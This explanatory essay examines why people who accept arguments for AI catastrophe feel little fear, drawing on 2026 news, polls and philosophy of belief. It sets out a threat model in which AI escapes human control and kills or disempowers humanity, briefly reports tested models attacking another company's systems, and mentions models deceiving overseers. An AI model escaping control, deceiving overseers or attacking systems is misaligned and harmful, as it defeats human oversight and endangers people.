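# Why people who accept AI catastrophe arguments often feel little fear

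## The puzzle of accepting the argument without feeling afraid

The belief-fear gap is the difference between how likely a person says a catastrophe is and how much fear that person feels about it. The gap can look very wide with artificial intelligence (AI). Some people, including researchers who build AI systems, say that AI could kill everyone within a decade or so, yet live much as they did before. Most of what psychologists know about this gap comes from earlier research on nuclear war and climate change, where they found similar patterns.

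The gap became a public topic in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on the social platform X that he was resigning from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend, replied publicly, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the exchange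 and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. GDN Online reported that he called the risk from existing models "low". He was worried about later systems that improve themselves.

Specialists had heard this warning before. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke traces the idea to papers that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, was publishing by 2008. He dates the shorthand "p(doom)", a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, to around 2010. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts at least four times since 2023 that people more senior than Coxon gave much the same warning to far smaller audiences. Researchers were used to such numbers, unlike most of the public. Axios' *AI's extinction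 debate breaks containment* explained that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce, just before take-off, a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe.

The tone puzzled people as much as the number did. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, Newport, who rejects the estimates, remarked that Anthropic's employees had "casually announced" that their work could kill billions. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) wrote that Hubinger seemed to be reporting possible extinction as "a fun little factoid". Wennerberg is willing to assume that the researchers mean what they say, but cannot understand how anyone could mean it and sound like that.

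### What the researchers accept

The AI catastrophe argument comes in many versions. A plain one runs:

1. Companies may soon build AI systems more capable than people at almost everything, including the work of building better AI.
2. Nobody yet has a reliable way to make such systems pursue the goals their makers intend.
3. A system with other goals would have reason to escape human control, since people could switch it off or get in its way.
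4. A system that capable might well succeed, and could then kill everyone or shut humanity out of power for good.
5. Companies may build such systems anyway, because each expects a less careful rival to do it first.

It follows that AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity, perhaps within years. When asked how, people who hold this view usually start with an engineered pathogen, which Goedecke considers the most plausible route, followed by nuclear war. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) discusses both loss of control and the separate worry that people will use powerful AI as a weapon.

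The argument's premises are hedged with "may" and "might", so its conclusion is a probability, which need not be high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on AI risk write, treats even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that they cannot be confident of surviving as enough to warrant caution and research. A person can therefore accept the whole argument and still expect to live to old age. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, also criticizes people for using "existential risk" to mean very different things, though it grants that Hubinger's "kill all humans" was at least clear. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". His probability is higher than Hubinger's, but the event is vaguer, so it is hard to say which estimate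 should be more frightening.

### Credence, fear, worry and concern

Much of the confusion over the gap between accepting the argument and feeling afraid comes from using one word, usually "worried", for several states. Credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Affect is felt emotion, as distinct from judgement. Fear is a form of affect that also involves the body. The heart speeds up, attention narrows, and the person wants to get away. Worry is repeated thinking about what may go wrong, and it can last for months without a racing heart. Concern is closer to a judgement that something matters and somebody ought to attend to it.

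Credence, worry, fear and concern do not always occur together. Suppose a family's daughter passed her driving test last week. Her brother knows and believes the accident figures for new drivers but gives them no further thought, so he has only credence. Her mother would put the chance of a crash tonight at one in many thousands but lies awake until she hears the car, so she has worry with very little credence. The next morning her father, in the passenger seat, feels his stomach drop when a lorry pulls out, although he can see that it will miss them. He is afraid for two seconds without ever believing they will crash. Her aunt has never looked at the figures, but she writes a letter saying the government should keep new drivers off the roads at night. She sleeps well, so she has concern without fear or worry.

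If a pollster asked this family whether they were "concerned about young drivers," all four might say yes. Much of the evidence about AI has the same problem.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Suppose that someone says, as Hubinger does, that the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%, and says it calmly. Three things then seem true of that person:

1. This person believes AI may well kill them soon.
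2. Anyone who believes that feels fear to match.
3. This person feels little fear.

At least one of these three claims must be false: the person believes the argument, people who believe it feel fear to match, and the person is not afraid. If the first two are true, the person is afraid despite seeming calm.

Probability and fear have no common unit, so about the best way to judge whether someone's fear matches a risk is to compare it with what the same person feels about other dangers. Spread evenly, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, which is several times the yearly risk of death for a healthy forty-year-old in a rich country. It is also about one in 35,000 a day, and few people worry much about odds like that. Hubinger doesn't spread the risk evenly, either. He puts most of it on systems that do not yet exist. How much fear his estimate warrants on an ordinary day is therefore less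 obvious than it first appears.

People think believers must be afraid mostly because they imagine themselves in the believer's place. Wennerberg says that if he thought there were a 10–50% chance of extinction next year, he would be out of his mind, and that most people would be too. The person interviewed in *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that anyone who earnestly held the high estimates might "go fairly crazy". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in every area.) But neither of them holds the belief, so their predictions of how it would feel are weak evidence about the people who do.

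Some explanations deny that the calm person believes the argument. The crudest is that the researchers are lying, to lift share prices or to bring in rules that would hurt competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, has a good reply: company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and experts with no ties to the industry are just as concerned. Coxon also told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before his equity would have vested. This suggests they are honest, but it doesn't settle whether an honest "10%" does what beliefs normally do, such as shaping a person's plans and expectations. Coxon seems to have had something like this in mind when he wrote that staff at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas staff at Anthropic understand the risks well and race regardless (thread reported in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic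 researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

Other explanations hold that people can believe the argument without fearing the outcome. In *Why Doesn’t the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026), who writes about the psychology of investing, distinguishes people who find the claims preposterous from people who feel little even when the probability is high, because the danger seems abstract and remote. On this view, a calm person's belief need not be flawed. Feelings depend on images and memories, and most people's memories of AI are of a helpful program.

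Some people who seem calm may be hiding their fear. Coxon says that executives and senior researchers choose sensible phrasing for the press, and that he hears "the same people express fear privately". He also told the BBC that people building the technology are "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned blog post. If he is right, people's posts on X are poor evidence of how afraid they are. Psychologists have paid less attention to fear that people hide from others than to fear they hide from themselves, by suppressing it or by turning their thoughts elsewhere. Turning away is hard to classify, because someone who never dwells on the danger may feel no fear most of the time but would feel it if they stopped to think.

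Other people's calm fits more than one of these families of explanation. Having unworried colleagues might lower a person's credence in catastrophe, or it might make them less afraid without changing their credence.

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, also on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how its writer read Yudkowsky's case for doom in 2022, found it intellectually convincing, and did little about it because it "didn't feel that real". Later, while working for an organisation focused on AI safety, the writer gave a p(doom) of 5–15%. The writer became afraid only in the summer of 2026, on learning that OpenAI models under test had attacked the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Looking back, the writer offers every kind of explanation: deep down, they had not believed the "really crazy stuff" would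 happen; the arguments had been less vivid than a real incident; and their doubt had been "a kind of protective emotional buffer", part of a search for an emotionally tolerable position. The account does not establish which of these explains the earlier lack of fear. The incident also raised the writer's estimate of the danger, so the new fear may simply have followed from the new belief.

### Missing fear and missing action

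People who find the calm suspicious often point to inaction. SmarterArticles calls the turnout at a London march in February 2026 its "most exact measure of the gap". About 300 people came to what the organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety. That is strikingly few given that majorities in polls call AI a threat to humanity, but low turnout doesn't show that people are unafraid. Somebody who is badly frightened may stay at home because they doubt that a march would change anything. After Coxon's post, a Fortune (2026) reporter described the public mood as "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next", which is fear, or at least worry, without action.

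People who feel calm may still be acting on their belief that AI is dangerous. Goedecke responds to the common retort that anyone who really believed in the danger would be bombing data centres. He says many researchers think that somebody will build superintelligence whatever they do, and that an aligned one might be humanity's best protection against the others. Given those beliefs, it makes sense to work at an AI lab. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the more cynical explanation that builders expect someone else to do it if they don't, and may as well get rich first. The page allows that this may contain "a grain of truth". Neither explanation depends on how frightened the builders are.

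### Whether fear ought to match

Explaining why people feel little fear does not settle whether they ought to feel more. In the days after Coxon's post, Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quoted C. S. Lewis's advice on living under the atomic bomb and substituted AI for the bomb. Lewis wrote that if the bomb is coming, people should be at their work, with their children or over a pint when it arrives, "not huddled together like frightened sheep". Lewis was not arguing that the bomb would never fall. Someone could take his advice, keep a 10% credence in catastrophe, and regard their calm as an achievement. Wennerberg finds much the same composure unsettling.

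The interviewer in the forum post about AGI makes a narrower objection to calm. On hearing that the high estimates might drive a person crazy, the interviewer called the remark telling, because someone who reasons partly to stay sane is probably not weighing the arguments impartially. That bias would make the person's estimate faulty even if fear did nobody any good.

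## What surveys show about belief, worry and priority

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI and human extinction many times since 2023. The share who seem to take the danger seriously ranges from 6% to 73%, and much of that spread comes from differences in the questions rather than changes of mind. Pollsters may ask how likely extinction is, how concerned people are about it, how much they worry about AI from day to day, or whether AI is one of their top political issues. A person can score high on one of these and low on another without contradiction.

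### Likelihood

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults online for POLITICO on 13–15 September 2026, about a week after Coxon's resignation. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. In total, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, including 70% of Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters.

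If the 17% meant their answer literally, one American adult in six was nearly sure that AI could end the world. "Moderate risk" is harder to interpret, since someone who puts the chance at 3% or at 40% might choose it. Neither answer is a report of fear, but Landymore (2026) covered the same poll under the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The Argument, an American political magazine, used a stricter word when it polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Adding a condition to the question can raise the figure again. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that half of Americans thought advanced AI "very likely" to cause significant harm to humanity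 if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Someone who expects proper safeguards can agree with that without being worried.

Few pollsters have asked people for a numerical estimate of the risk. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, did so on 2–3 June 2023, when it asked 2,407 US adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean 26%, but the most common was around 1%, and 13% of respondents said there was no chance at all. The survey predates most of what the public has heard about AI, but its results suggest that the typical American's low level of fear in 2023 needs little explanation. Spread evenly to 2100, a 15% risk is about 0.2% a year, similar to a healthy forty-year-old's ordinary yearly risk of death.

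### Concern

The highest figure comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. Among US adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so loss of control was not the main worry for most respondents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though such harm can fall far short of extinction.

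YouGov has the most useful series because it has repeatedly asked nearly the same question about how concerned people are that AI might wipe out humanity. In April 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, 18% of 1,000 adult citizens were very concerned and 28% were somewhat concerned. Three years later, YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April and got 18% and 27%. The total was almost unchanged despite the developments in AI between the two surveys.

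Liberals and conservatives have moved apart, though. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026, but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. The overall figure was still flat in April 2026, so either most of the liberals' rise came later or a fall in other people's concern offset it. Views of AI's risks in general also divide by party. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Because concern about AI ending humanity rose on only one side of politics, the change looks more like a shift in political judgement than spreading dread, although liberals may well have become more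 frightened too.

The difference between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September may partly reflect rising alarm, but the two polls aren't directly comparable. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than YouGov's "will cause the end of the human race". YouGov also recorded 18% as "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer.

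### Daily worry

Rethink Priorities has come closest to asking about fear, by asking people how much they worry in their daily lives about the effects AI might have on them or on society. It ran the first of its four published rounds on 14 April 2023 and the second as part of the June survey that also asked for extinction estimates. *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) reports a larger third round, which ran from July to September 2024. The fourth ran from February to April 2025.

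| Survey | US adults | Not at all | A fair amount | At most "only a little bit" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 2,444 | 27% | 21% | 71% |
| June 2023 | 2,407 | 24% | 24% | 68% |
| July–September 2024 | 4,890 | 19% | 27% | 60% |
| February–April 2025 | about 5,600 | 19% | 29% | 56% |

Worry has grown slowly, and it rose only slightly between 2024 and 2025. In 2024, only 14% of respondents worried a lot or nearly all the time. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave of the larger survey for later in 2025 to see whether worry was levelling off, but it does not appear to have published any AI results from that wave. The published results therefore end well before September 2026.

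These questions cover everything AI might do, including taking jobs and spreading lies. The share who worry daily about extinction can only be smaller.

Other pollsters have asked about emotions without asking how often people feel them. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that in August 2026 half of Americans said they were worried about AI. The share who said they were angry had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%, a bigger change than most surveys of worry have found.

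Chapman University's yearly survey asks Americans how afraid they are of dozens of dangers. AI entered its top ten for the first time in 2026, at 51.9%, according to Madata.GR's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στους δέκα μεγαλύτερους φόβους των Αμερικανών για πρώτη φορά* (2026). But Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) describes this as fear of what AI might do to politics or the economy. The previous year's AI item was about replacing people at work. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), 49.2% said they were afraid or very afraid of it, slightly fewer than the 50.7% who said so of companies tracking their personal data. Half the country probably doesn't feel its heart race at the thought of data tracking, so even "afraid" seems to mean something milder in a survey than it does in immediate physical danger.

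### Political priority

The Argument's poll produced the most quoted evidence of a gap between belief and priority. In it, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The 25% who thought extinction likely and did not name AI made up about 93% of those who thought it likely (25 out of 27). The magazine's headline says that these people "don't care".

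The figure is less damning than it sounds, because 94% of all voters left AI out of their top two. Suppose that expecting extinction had no bearing whatever on which issues a voter picked. Then 94% of the 27% would still have left AI out, which is 25.4% of the sample, almost exactly what The Argument found. Put the other way, about 7% of those who thought extinction likely named AI, against 5% or 6% of everyone else. (The published figures are rounded, so the 7% could really be anything from about 4% to 11%.)

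Voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to call AI a top issue. In one way this is odder than the headline finding, since people who expect AI to kill everyone might mention it more often. Many of them may not have seriously believed AI would end humanity when they answered "likely".

Lakshya Jain, who directs The Argument's political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs offered a different reading of the results. In their view, the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI affecting their own lives, and then opinion can move fast. Jain compared it to abortion, where polls had not shown how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The poll gives this view slight support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, where AI has already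 arrived. YouGov's April 2026 figures also fit this view, with 61% expecting AI to affect society a lot but only 19% expecting it to affect their own lives a lot.

### Could the gap be an artefact?

There is good reason to think that people form some of their stated beliefs partly in response to the interview, which would make the gap between belief and fear look wider than it is.

People tend to agree with what a pollster puts to them. Some questions openly invite agreement. Verasight's *AI leaves more Americans anxious than excited* (2026) rests partly on asking people whether they agree that "I feel anxious about the rise of AI". Asking people to rate one danger at a time has a similar effect. In April 2023, YouGov first asked Americans about the end of the human race in general, and 43% were concerned. It then asked about nine possible causes, and 83% were concerned about at least one.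 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes. At least 40% of the sample therefore expressed concern about extinction only when asked about specific causes.

Fewer people name AI when they have to choose among causes of extinction. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to pick up to three of the likeliest causes of human extinction. Of these, 16% picked AI, 55% picked nuclear war and only 2% picked an alien invasion. In the 2023 poll, which asked about each cause separately, 44% had called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. Limiting people to three picks has the opposite bias and understates concern about AI, since somebody who gives AI a 10% chance may still think three other causes likelier. The share who consider AI a likely cause of extinction presumably lies between 16% and 44%.

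YouGov also tested whether its first AI question had been leading. An earlier poll that month, of 20,810 adults, had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" just before asking about extinction. For the second poll, YouGov dropped that preamble, let people say that AI extinction was impossible, and asked about other causes as well. In both polls, 46% were concerned. The result therefore seems stable under changes of this size, but that doesn't show that people had thought carefully about their answers, since they might answer just as consistently about aliens.

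Some respondents probably make up an opinion on the spot. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center, which surveys American public opinion, told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that her team sticks to broad attitudes when it surveys the public about AI. She thinks of her retired aunt, who would stumble over a phrase like "AI recognises patterns in data". Estimating the probability that superhuman AI ends humanity by 2100 is harder still. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked people to choose from verbal options and estimated that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI "not at all likely". Seven weeks later it asked for percentages, and half of people gave about 15% or more. The April questions covered the next 10 and 50 years, not the period to 2100, which explains part of the difference but probably not all of it. Rethink Priorities warned that the answers could depend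 heavily on the response options and that people may not grasp what their percentages imply.

People who answer "50%" when they have no idea can distort a survey's average. Suppose three in ten respondents do this and the rest average 16%. The mean is then 26%, the same as Rethink Priorities found, even if no one who had thought about the question believed the risk was that high. It is unknown whether this happened in 2023. People who say 50% to mean "no idea" will also not feel a matching level of fear, so they will look like striking cases of the gap between belief and fear.

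The word "concerned" is also ambiguous, because people can use it to report a judgement when the pollster wants to measure a feeling. In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found 38% of Americans very concerned about AI in general. In September 38% were very concerned about AI threatening human survival. The samples were different and much happened in between, but many people seem to have one level of disapproval of AI and report it whatever the question. When YouGov asked in March 2026 about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, 41% were concerned, close to the 45% for AI a few weeks later. Nor does people's concern increase with the size of the disaster. In YouGov's April poll 63% were very concerned about deepfakes and 18% about the end of humanity.

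Priority questions are the weakest evidence about fear, because respondents are choosing what politics should be about. A voter who can pick only two issues may be terrified of AI and still name prices and health care, because those hurt now or because no candidate has a plan for AI. Low priority does not mean indifference. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Older evidence also supports this. Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) describes a follow-up with people who disagreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority. Of these people, 36% said other problems mattered more, and 23%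 rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

### Belief and feeling in the same people

Most of these polls cannot show whether individual people think catastrophe is likely without fearing it. If 27% of one sample think extinction is likely and 14% of another worry a lot, the people who worry may also be the ones who think extinction is likely. A survey can reveal a gap between belief and fear only if it asks the same respondents both questions and someone compares each person's answers.

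A few surveys have asked about both belief and worry. In April and June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked people how much they worried about AI in daily life and how likely they thought it was to cause human extinction. Its report on the April survey also analyzes how people's attitudes toward AI are related. In early 2025, its researchers found that people who worried more about AI also tended to agree more that it "poses significant danger". Belief and worry are therefore at least somewhat related, but worry could rise with belief and still be low even among the people most convinced.

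In an April 2023 YouGov survey, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned about this, so in the totals concern was about as common as belief. The large gap was for an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% were concerned about, perhaps because many believers see nothing to fear in it.

YouGov's April 2026 poll let people tick any words that described how they felt about advances in AI, and 23% ticked "scared". Later in the questionnaire, 45% said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Even if everyone who ticked "scared" was also concerned about extinction, 22% of the sample were concerned without ticking it. That is about half of the concerned group, and the real share is probably higher. This is the best sign in any of these polls that many people can express concern about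 extinction without reporting fear, although the tick-box question didn't measure how strong or frequent the feeling was.

In a better survey, researchers would first ask people what they had worried about in the past week and whether it had kept them awake, before mentioning AI. They would then ask for the chance of several dangers over the next ten years, including AI, nuclear war, a fatal illness and something absurd such as an alien invasion, and would accept "no idea" as an answer. They would also ask how often and how strongly each person had felt afraid of each danger. The absurd item would help identify people who agree with everything. The familiar dangers would show how much fear each person normally feels at a given probability, so researchers could see whether AI causes less.

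The researcher would also need to survey the same people again some months later, because a percentage that someone made up on the spot is likely to change. This is feasible, since 1,241 of the 1,320 adults whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed about AI in June and July had also taken part in its previous survey, in February and March.

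## Whether assent to an argument is full belief

Some people have read the AI catastrophe argument carefully, cannot find a flaw in it and give the same p(doom) when asked again six months later. Their estimate is harder to discount than a percentage made up for a pollster. They clearly assent to something, but philosophers have long suspected that people can assent sincerely without fully believing, and have described several ways this can happen. These philosophers were writing about religion, superstition and prejudice rather than AI, and they reasoned mostly from imagined cases. Their distinctions help describe what may be going on in a calm person, but they don't show how often it happens.

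### From "no fear" to "no real belief"

The suspicion that calm people do not mean what they say rests on an argument like this:

1. Believing something includes being disposed to feel as if it were true.
2. Anyone who felt as if AI might soon kill them would be afraid.
3. The calm person is not afraid, even when thinking about it.
4. So the calm person does not really believe that AI might soon kill them.

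Gilbert Ryle in 1949 described a belief as a bundle of tendencies, including tendencies to feel. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Ryle's example of a skater who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. The skater tells people so and draws conclusions from it, but is also "prone to skate warily, to shudder, to dwell in imagination on possible disasters". Someone who said the ice was thin and then skated across it humming would puzzle onlookers, much as Hubinger puzzled Wennerberg.

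But the conclusion follows only if the feeling is necessary for belief, and Ryle's skater could lose the shudder and keep everything else. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000) builds on Ryle but holds that no single disposition is necessary or sufficient for a belief. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so, go to the fridge when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest and feel surprised if the shelf is empty. A stingy man who offers his guest nothing may believe it as firmly as anyone. Schwitzgebel concedes that missing feelings are harder to explain away than missing behaviour. People may have many reasons not to offer a beer, but it is difficult to imagine a man who fully believes the beer is there and feels no surprise when it isn't.

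The more serious objection is that belief may show itself in inference and planning without any emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* gives the usual definition, roughly taking something to be the case, which doesn't mention emotion. A healthy woman of forty who knows that she will die has made a will, named guardians for her children and bought life insurance, and she would bet any sum that she won't be alive in a hundred years. She may go for months without fearing death, but no one doubts that she believes she will die. If planning and inference are enough for belief in her case, they should be enough for someone who expects AI to be dangerous and changed careers because of it, but feels little fear.

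This comparison faces two objections. The woman learned as a child that she would die, and she may have been frightened then and grown used to it since. Someone who came to expect an AI catastrophe last spring hasn't had years to get used to the idea, so their calm needs more explaining than hers. Some people would also deny that she fully believes she will die. In Tolstoy's *The Death of Ivan Ilyich*, the dying man remembers a syllogism from his logic textbook: Caius is a man, men are mortal, therefore Caius is mortal. It had always seemed to him true of Caius, but not of himself.

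### Assent to a notion

John Henry Newman, the Victorian theologian, would have called Ivan Ilyich's assent notional. In *Notional and Real Assent*, a chapter of his *Grammar of Assent* (1870), he distinguishes two ways of holding the same proposition. In real assent, the words stand for things, which a person grasps through images drawn from experience, while in notional assent they stand for abstractions. The philosopher H. H. Price gives a secular example in his lecture *Newman's Distinction between Real and Notional Assent*. Everybody agrees that the United States is a very large country, but a traveller who spends three and a half days crossing it by train realises how large it is.

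Notional assent can be entirely sincere. Newman called its weakest form profession, which he thought was little more than repeating what one's circle says. Its firmest form, speculation, is the conscious acceptance of a conclusion as true. Someone who picked up the phrase "existential risk" at work may only profess the danger, while someone who has worked through the argument has reached speculation. But Newman thought that only real assent, which he also called belief, engages the passions and through them affects conduct. "No man will be a martyr for a conclusion," he wrote. Coxon did give up his unvested equity for a conclusion, though he may well have been frightened too.

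Newman gives the example of the Duke of Wellington's published warning about Britain's defences, which nobody disputed and which had no effect for years. Eleven years later, after an attempt on Louis Napoleon's life, French colonels turned their anger on Britain. People could now imagine the threat, and they formed volunteer corps. The forum writer frightened by the Hugging Face attack went through a similar change. In both cases, new evidence may explain some of the alarm. The colonels' anger, for example, made a French attack more likely as well as easier to imagine.

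Price also reports that Newman thought people could grasp conditional sentences only notionally, even "if the kitchen door is open, the cat has already eaten the fish". The AI catastrophe argument consists largely of such sentences. If Newman was right, even a sound argument could not frighten people until they pictured the catastrophe. It might not frighten them even then, because he accepted that a vivid image can fail to move a particular person. Psychologists have since studied how far fear depends on mental imagery.

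Newman therefore supports the charge of disbelief less than he first seems to. In his vocabulary the calm person lacks "belief", meaning a concrete grasp of the danger, but does not doubt that the proposition is true.

In *Intuitive and Reflective Beliefs*, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber (1997) distinguishes two kinds of belief by how people use them when nobody is discussing them. People treat an intuitive belief as a plain fact and use it as a premise wherever it is relevant. A reflective belief is embedded in another belief that supports it, as in "the railway clerk said that the last Sunday train to Oxford is at 11:45". People will assert and defend a reflective belief, but they don't automatically combine it with everything else they know.

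Many people may hold the AI argument's conclusion as a reflective belief, such as "experts I trust think AI could kill everyone" or "I can't see what is wrong with the argument that it will". They would then repeat the conclusion when asked, but not think of it when choosing a thirty-year mortgage. Sperber thinks such caution is often sensible, because people only half understand many of the claims they accept and could contradict themselves without noticing if they used those claims freely as premises. A reflective belief can also become an intuitive one. Most travellers who trusted the clerk, for example, would soon just know when the train leaves.

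### Beliefs for some occasions

People can also reason thoroughly from a claim they do not believe. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when the question comes up, and acceptance as a policy of using something as a premise, whether or not it feels true. People choose what to accept, and they either accept a thing or they don't, but belief is involuntary and comes in degrees. Cohen asked whether a jury's verdict should express belief or acceptance. A juror who has read about an inadmissible confession may feel sure that the defendant is guilty but still accept, for the purposes of the trial, that he is innocent.

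Engineers do something similar when they design an aircraft to fly after an engine fails. They assume the failure without expecting it on any particular flight, and it would be odd if this frightened them. An AI safety researcher may likewise spend the day assuming that a model will try to deceive its overseers, because designing a good test requires it. Such a researcher's calm needs no special explanation. But acceptance doesn't fit Hubinger's remark about extinction very well, because "above 10%" was his estimate of how likely it is rather than a working assumption.

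The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen (2014) argues in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief* that the word "belief" covers two different states. Factual beliefs guide people in every practical setting, supply the background for their other thinking and tend to give way to contrary evidence. Religious credences (his "credence" is not a probability) mostly operate in particular settings. People elaborate on them freely, treat them as a guide to how one ought to live, and may drop them when a special authority loses its standing. He cites Astuti and Harris's experiments with the Vezo of Madagascar, who treat dead ancestors as powerful when building tombs or interpreting dreams but describe death as total annihilation in other contexts.

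An outsider might suspect that some people hold their p(doom) like this, with conviction at a conference but hardly at all when planning their finances. Van Leeuwen does not apply his theory to AI, but his remarks on evidence suggest a way to check. Factual beliefs respond to evidence, as the forum writer's estimate did when it rose after a real incident. Someone who changed their estimate only when an admired researcher did would seem more likely to hold it as a religious credence, although deferring to an expert can also be a sensible use of evidence.

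"Belief in belief" is even further from belief. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase in *Breaking the Spell* (2006) for the conviction that belief in God is a good thing, which people can hold without believing in God. Yudkowsky applied it more widely in a 2007 essay, using Carl Sagan's story of a man who says he has a dragon in his garage. When a visitor asks to see it, the man says it is invisible. When the visitor proposes listening for its breathing, he says it makes no sound, and when the visitor wants to throw flour in the air to show its outline, he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man always knows in advance which result he will have to explain away. He expects what he would find in an empty garage, but he thinks he ought to believe in the dragon.

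Some people who regard a high p(doom) as a mark of seriousness may assent to the argument without fully believing it. They would readily state a high number and feel uneasy about seeming complacent, but they would not expect anything unusual to happen.

### Fear that ignores belief

A person standing on a glass floor can feel fear without believing there is any danger, which is the reverse of the calm person's case. The Grand Canyon Skywalk is a horseshoe-shaped glass walkway 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, and some visitors cling to the side. Tamar Gendler (2007), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that those who walk to the middle fully believe it will hold, since nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. If asked, they say it is safe, and they would bet on it and rely on it in further reasoning. Yet the sight of what looks like a cliff edge makes them anxious, and their muscles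 prepare to retreat.

Gendler calls this state an alief, an automatic response that joins a representation to a feeling and a readiness to act. She describes its content on the Skywalk as something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!" Critics and Gendler herself have questioned whether alief is a single state or just a new name for a bundle of familiar ones, but in either case fear is not enough to show belief.

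She also describes experiments by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, which show how little such feelings depend on what people think is true. Subjects watched the experimenters pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled one as sugar and the other as "not sodium cyanide, not poison". They were still reluctant to consume sugar from the second bottle, because they were responding to the word "poison". If people can feel alarm because of a word they know to be irrelevant, they can presumably also fail to feel it about a danger they believe in when nothing around them sets it off. Someone reading about superintelligence in a quiet office has little besides the text to alarm them.

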